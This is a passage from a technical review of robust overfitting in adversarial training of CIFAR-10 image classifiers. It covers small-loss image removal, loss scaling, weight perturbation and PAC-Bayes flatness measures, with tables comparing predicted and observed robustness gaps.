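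To test this, they trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and removed images according to their loss. Removing small-loss images from the start of training eliminated robust overfitting, while removing large-loss images from epoch 100 did not. The two removals started at different times, so the comparison is imperfect. In a further experiment, images whose loss became small after the learning rate dropped caused more of the overfitting than those whose loss was already small, and accounted for most of it. Small loss can't be harmful in itself, because under weak attacks most training images have small losses and no robust overfitting occurs. Yu and colleagues attribute the overfitting to the mismatch between a strong attack and a small loss.

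A PAC-Bayes bound would not have predicted this result. Discarding images lowers $n$, which raises the complexity term at a fixed KL divergence. Selecting the discarded images by their loss also makes the remaining ones depend on the network, so the theorem no longer applies in its usual form.

Yu and colleagues then kept all the images but used two methods to hinder the network from fitting those with a loss below 1.5. Loss scaling multiplies each small loss by the factor that raises it to 1.5. The gradient grows by the same factor, 15 for a loss of 0.1, and the oversized steps stop the network from fitting the image closely. The other method perturbs the weights as AWP does, but computes the perturbation from the small-loss images alone. The table gives robust test accuracy in percent.

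| Training | Gradient attack: best / last | AutoAttack: best / last |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial | 52.3 / 44.4 | 48.0 / 42.1 |
| Loss scaling | 56.9 / 56.9 | 28.1 / 26.9 |
| Perturbation for small-loss images | 58.5 / 57.7 | 50.7 / 50.3 |

Yu and colleagues use "robustness gap" to mean the difference in robustness between the best and last checkpoints, not between training and test images. Both methods nearly closed this gap, but avoiding a late decline does not guarantee a robust network. Loss scaling left the network far less robust under AutoAttack because it makes networks vulnerable to attacks that rescale the class scores.

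The weight perturbation does seem to work by preventing the model from fitting the training images closely. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) found that more than 40% of training images ended with a loss below 0.5 under plain adversarial training, compared with 20% under Yu and colleagues' weight perturbation. With the perturbation, the average probability of the correct class stayed near 0.4.

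This explanation competes with flatness, though both could describe the same training process. Shifting the weights raises the loss on images that the network has fitted closely, so training for flatness also prevents very small losses. The two explanations differ on which direction of shift should matter. AWP follows the gradient of the total loss, to which small-loss images contribute little. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the correct class's score has size $1-p$, where $p$ is that class's probability. This is 0.10 for an image with loss 0.1 and 0.86 for one with loss 2. Yu and colleagues ignore the large-loss images, so their shift is not the worst one for the average loss in AWP's version of the bound. Their method still reached 58.5% accuracy under the gradient attack, about three points above the AWP paper's result with the same architecture and schedule.

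That comparison uses results from two different papers, and it favours the small-loss account but does not settle it. A decisive experiment would measure flatness in networks trained by loss scaling, which does not perturb the weights. If those networks were sharp and still avoided the late decline, flatness could not be necessary for avoiding it.

### Predictions and outcomes

Kim and colleagues calculated how well each measure ranked networks by robust gap when only one training choice changed. The table gives the average rank correlation for four choices, with cross-entropy and both flatness measures computed on attacked training images. The bounds predict a positive correlation for every measure except cross-entropy.

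| Measure | AWP or not | Augmentation | Extra data | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes flatness | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Average-case flatness | −0.21 | −0.43 | −0.32 | −0.30 |
| Product of spectral norms | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Cross-entropy | −0.59 | −0.61 | −0.59 | −0.58 |

PAC-Bayes flatness usually predicts correctly whether the gap grows or shrinks, but cross-entropy, which only measures how closely the network fits its training images, does about as well. The correlations also vary widely, with standard deviations between 0.44 and 0.75.

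The last table compares the predictions with the outcomes, including those for the trace penalty and S2O. Changes are relative to plain adversarial training run to the end, unless otherwise noted. A dash means the outcome was not clearly measured.

| Change to training | What the bounds predict for the gap | Training robustness | Test robustness | Robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP, γ = 0.001 to 0.005 | Smaller (flatness term) | Lower | Higher | Smaller |
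| AWP, γ raised to 0.02 | Smaller still | Lower than at smaller γ | Lower than at smaller γ | Smallest |
| Random noise, up to 0.3 | Smaller (flatness term) | – | Almost unchanged | – |
| Random noise, 0.6 or more | Smaller still | Much lower | Lower | – |
| Trace penalty | Smaller (flatness term) | – | Higher on ImageNet | – |
| S2O, α = 0.1 | No clear prediction | Slightly lower | Higher | Smaller |
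| Early stopping | Smaller, if the weights are flatter | Lower | Higher | Much smaller |
| Stronger weight decay | Smaller with fixed noise, unchanged with relative noise | – | Slightly higher at the end, no clear gain at the peak | – |
| Cutout or mixup | No clear prediction | – | Higher at the end, same peak | – |
| Spectral normalization | Smaller (spectral complexity) | Slightly lower | Higher | Smaller |
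| Extra images | Smaller (sample size) | Lower | Higher | Much smaller |
| Wider network | Larger (number of weights) | – | Higher | – |
| Removing small-loss images | Larger (sample size) | – | No late decline | – |
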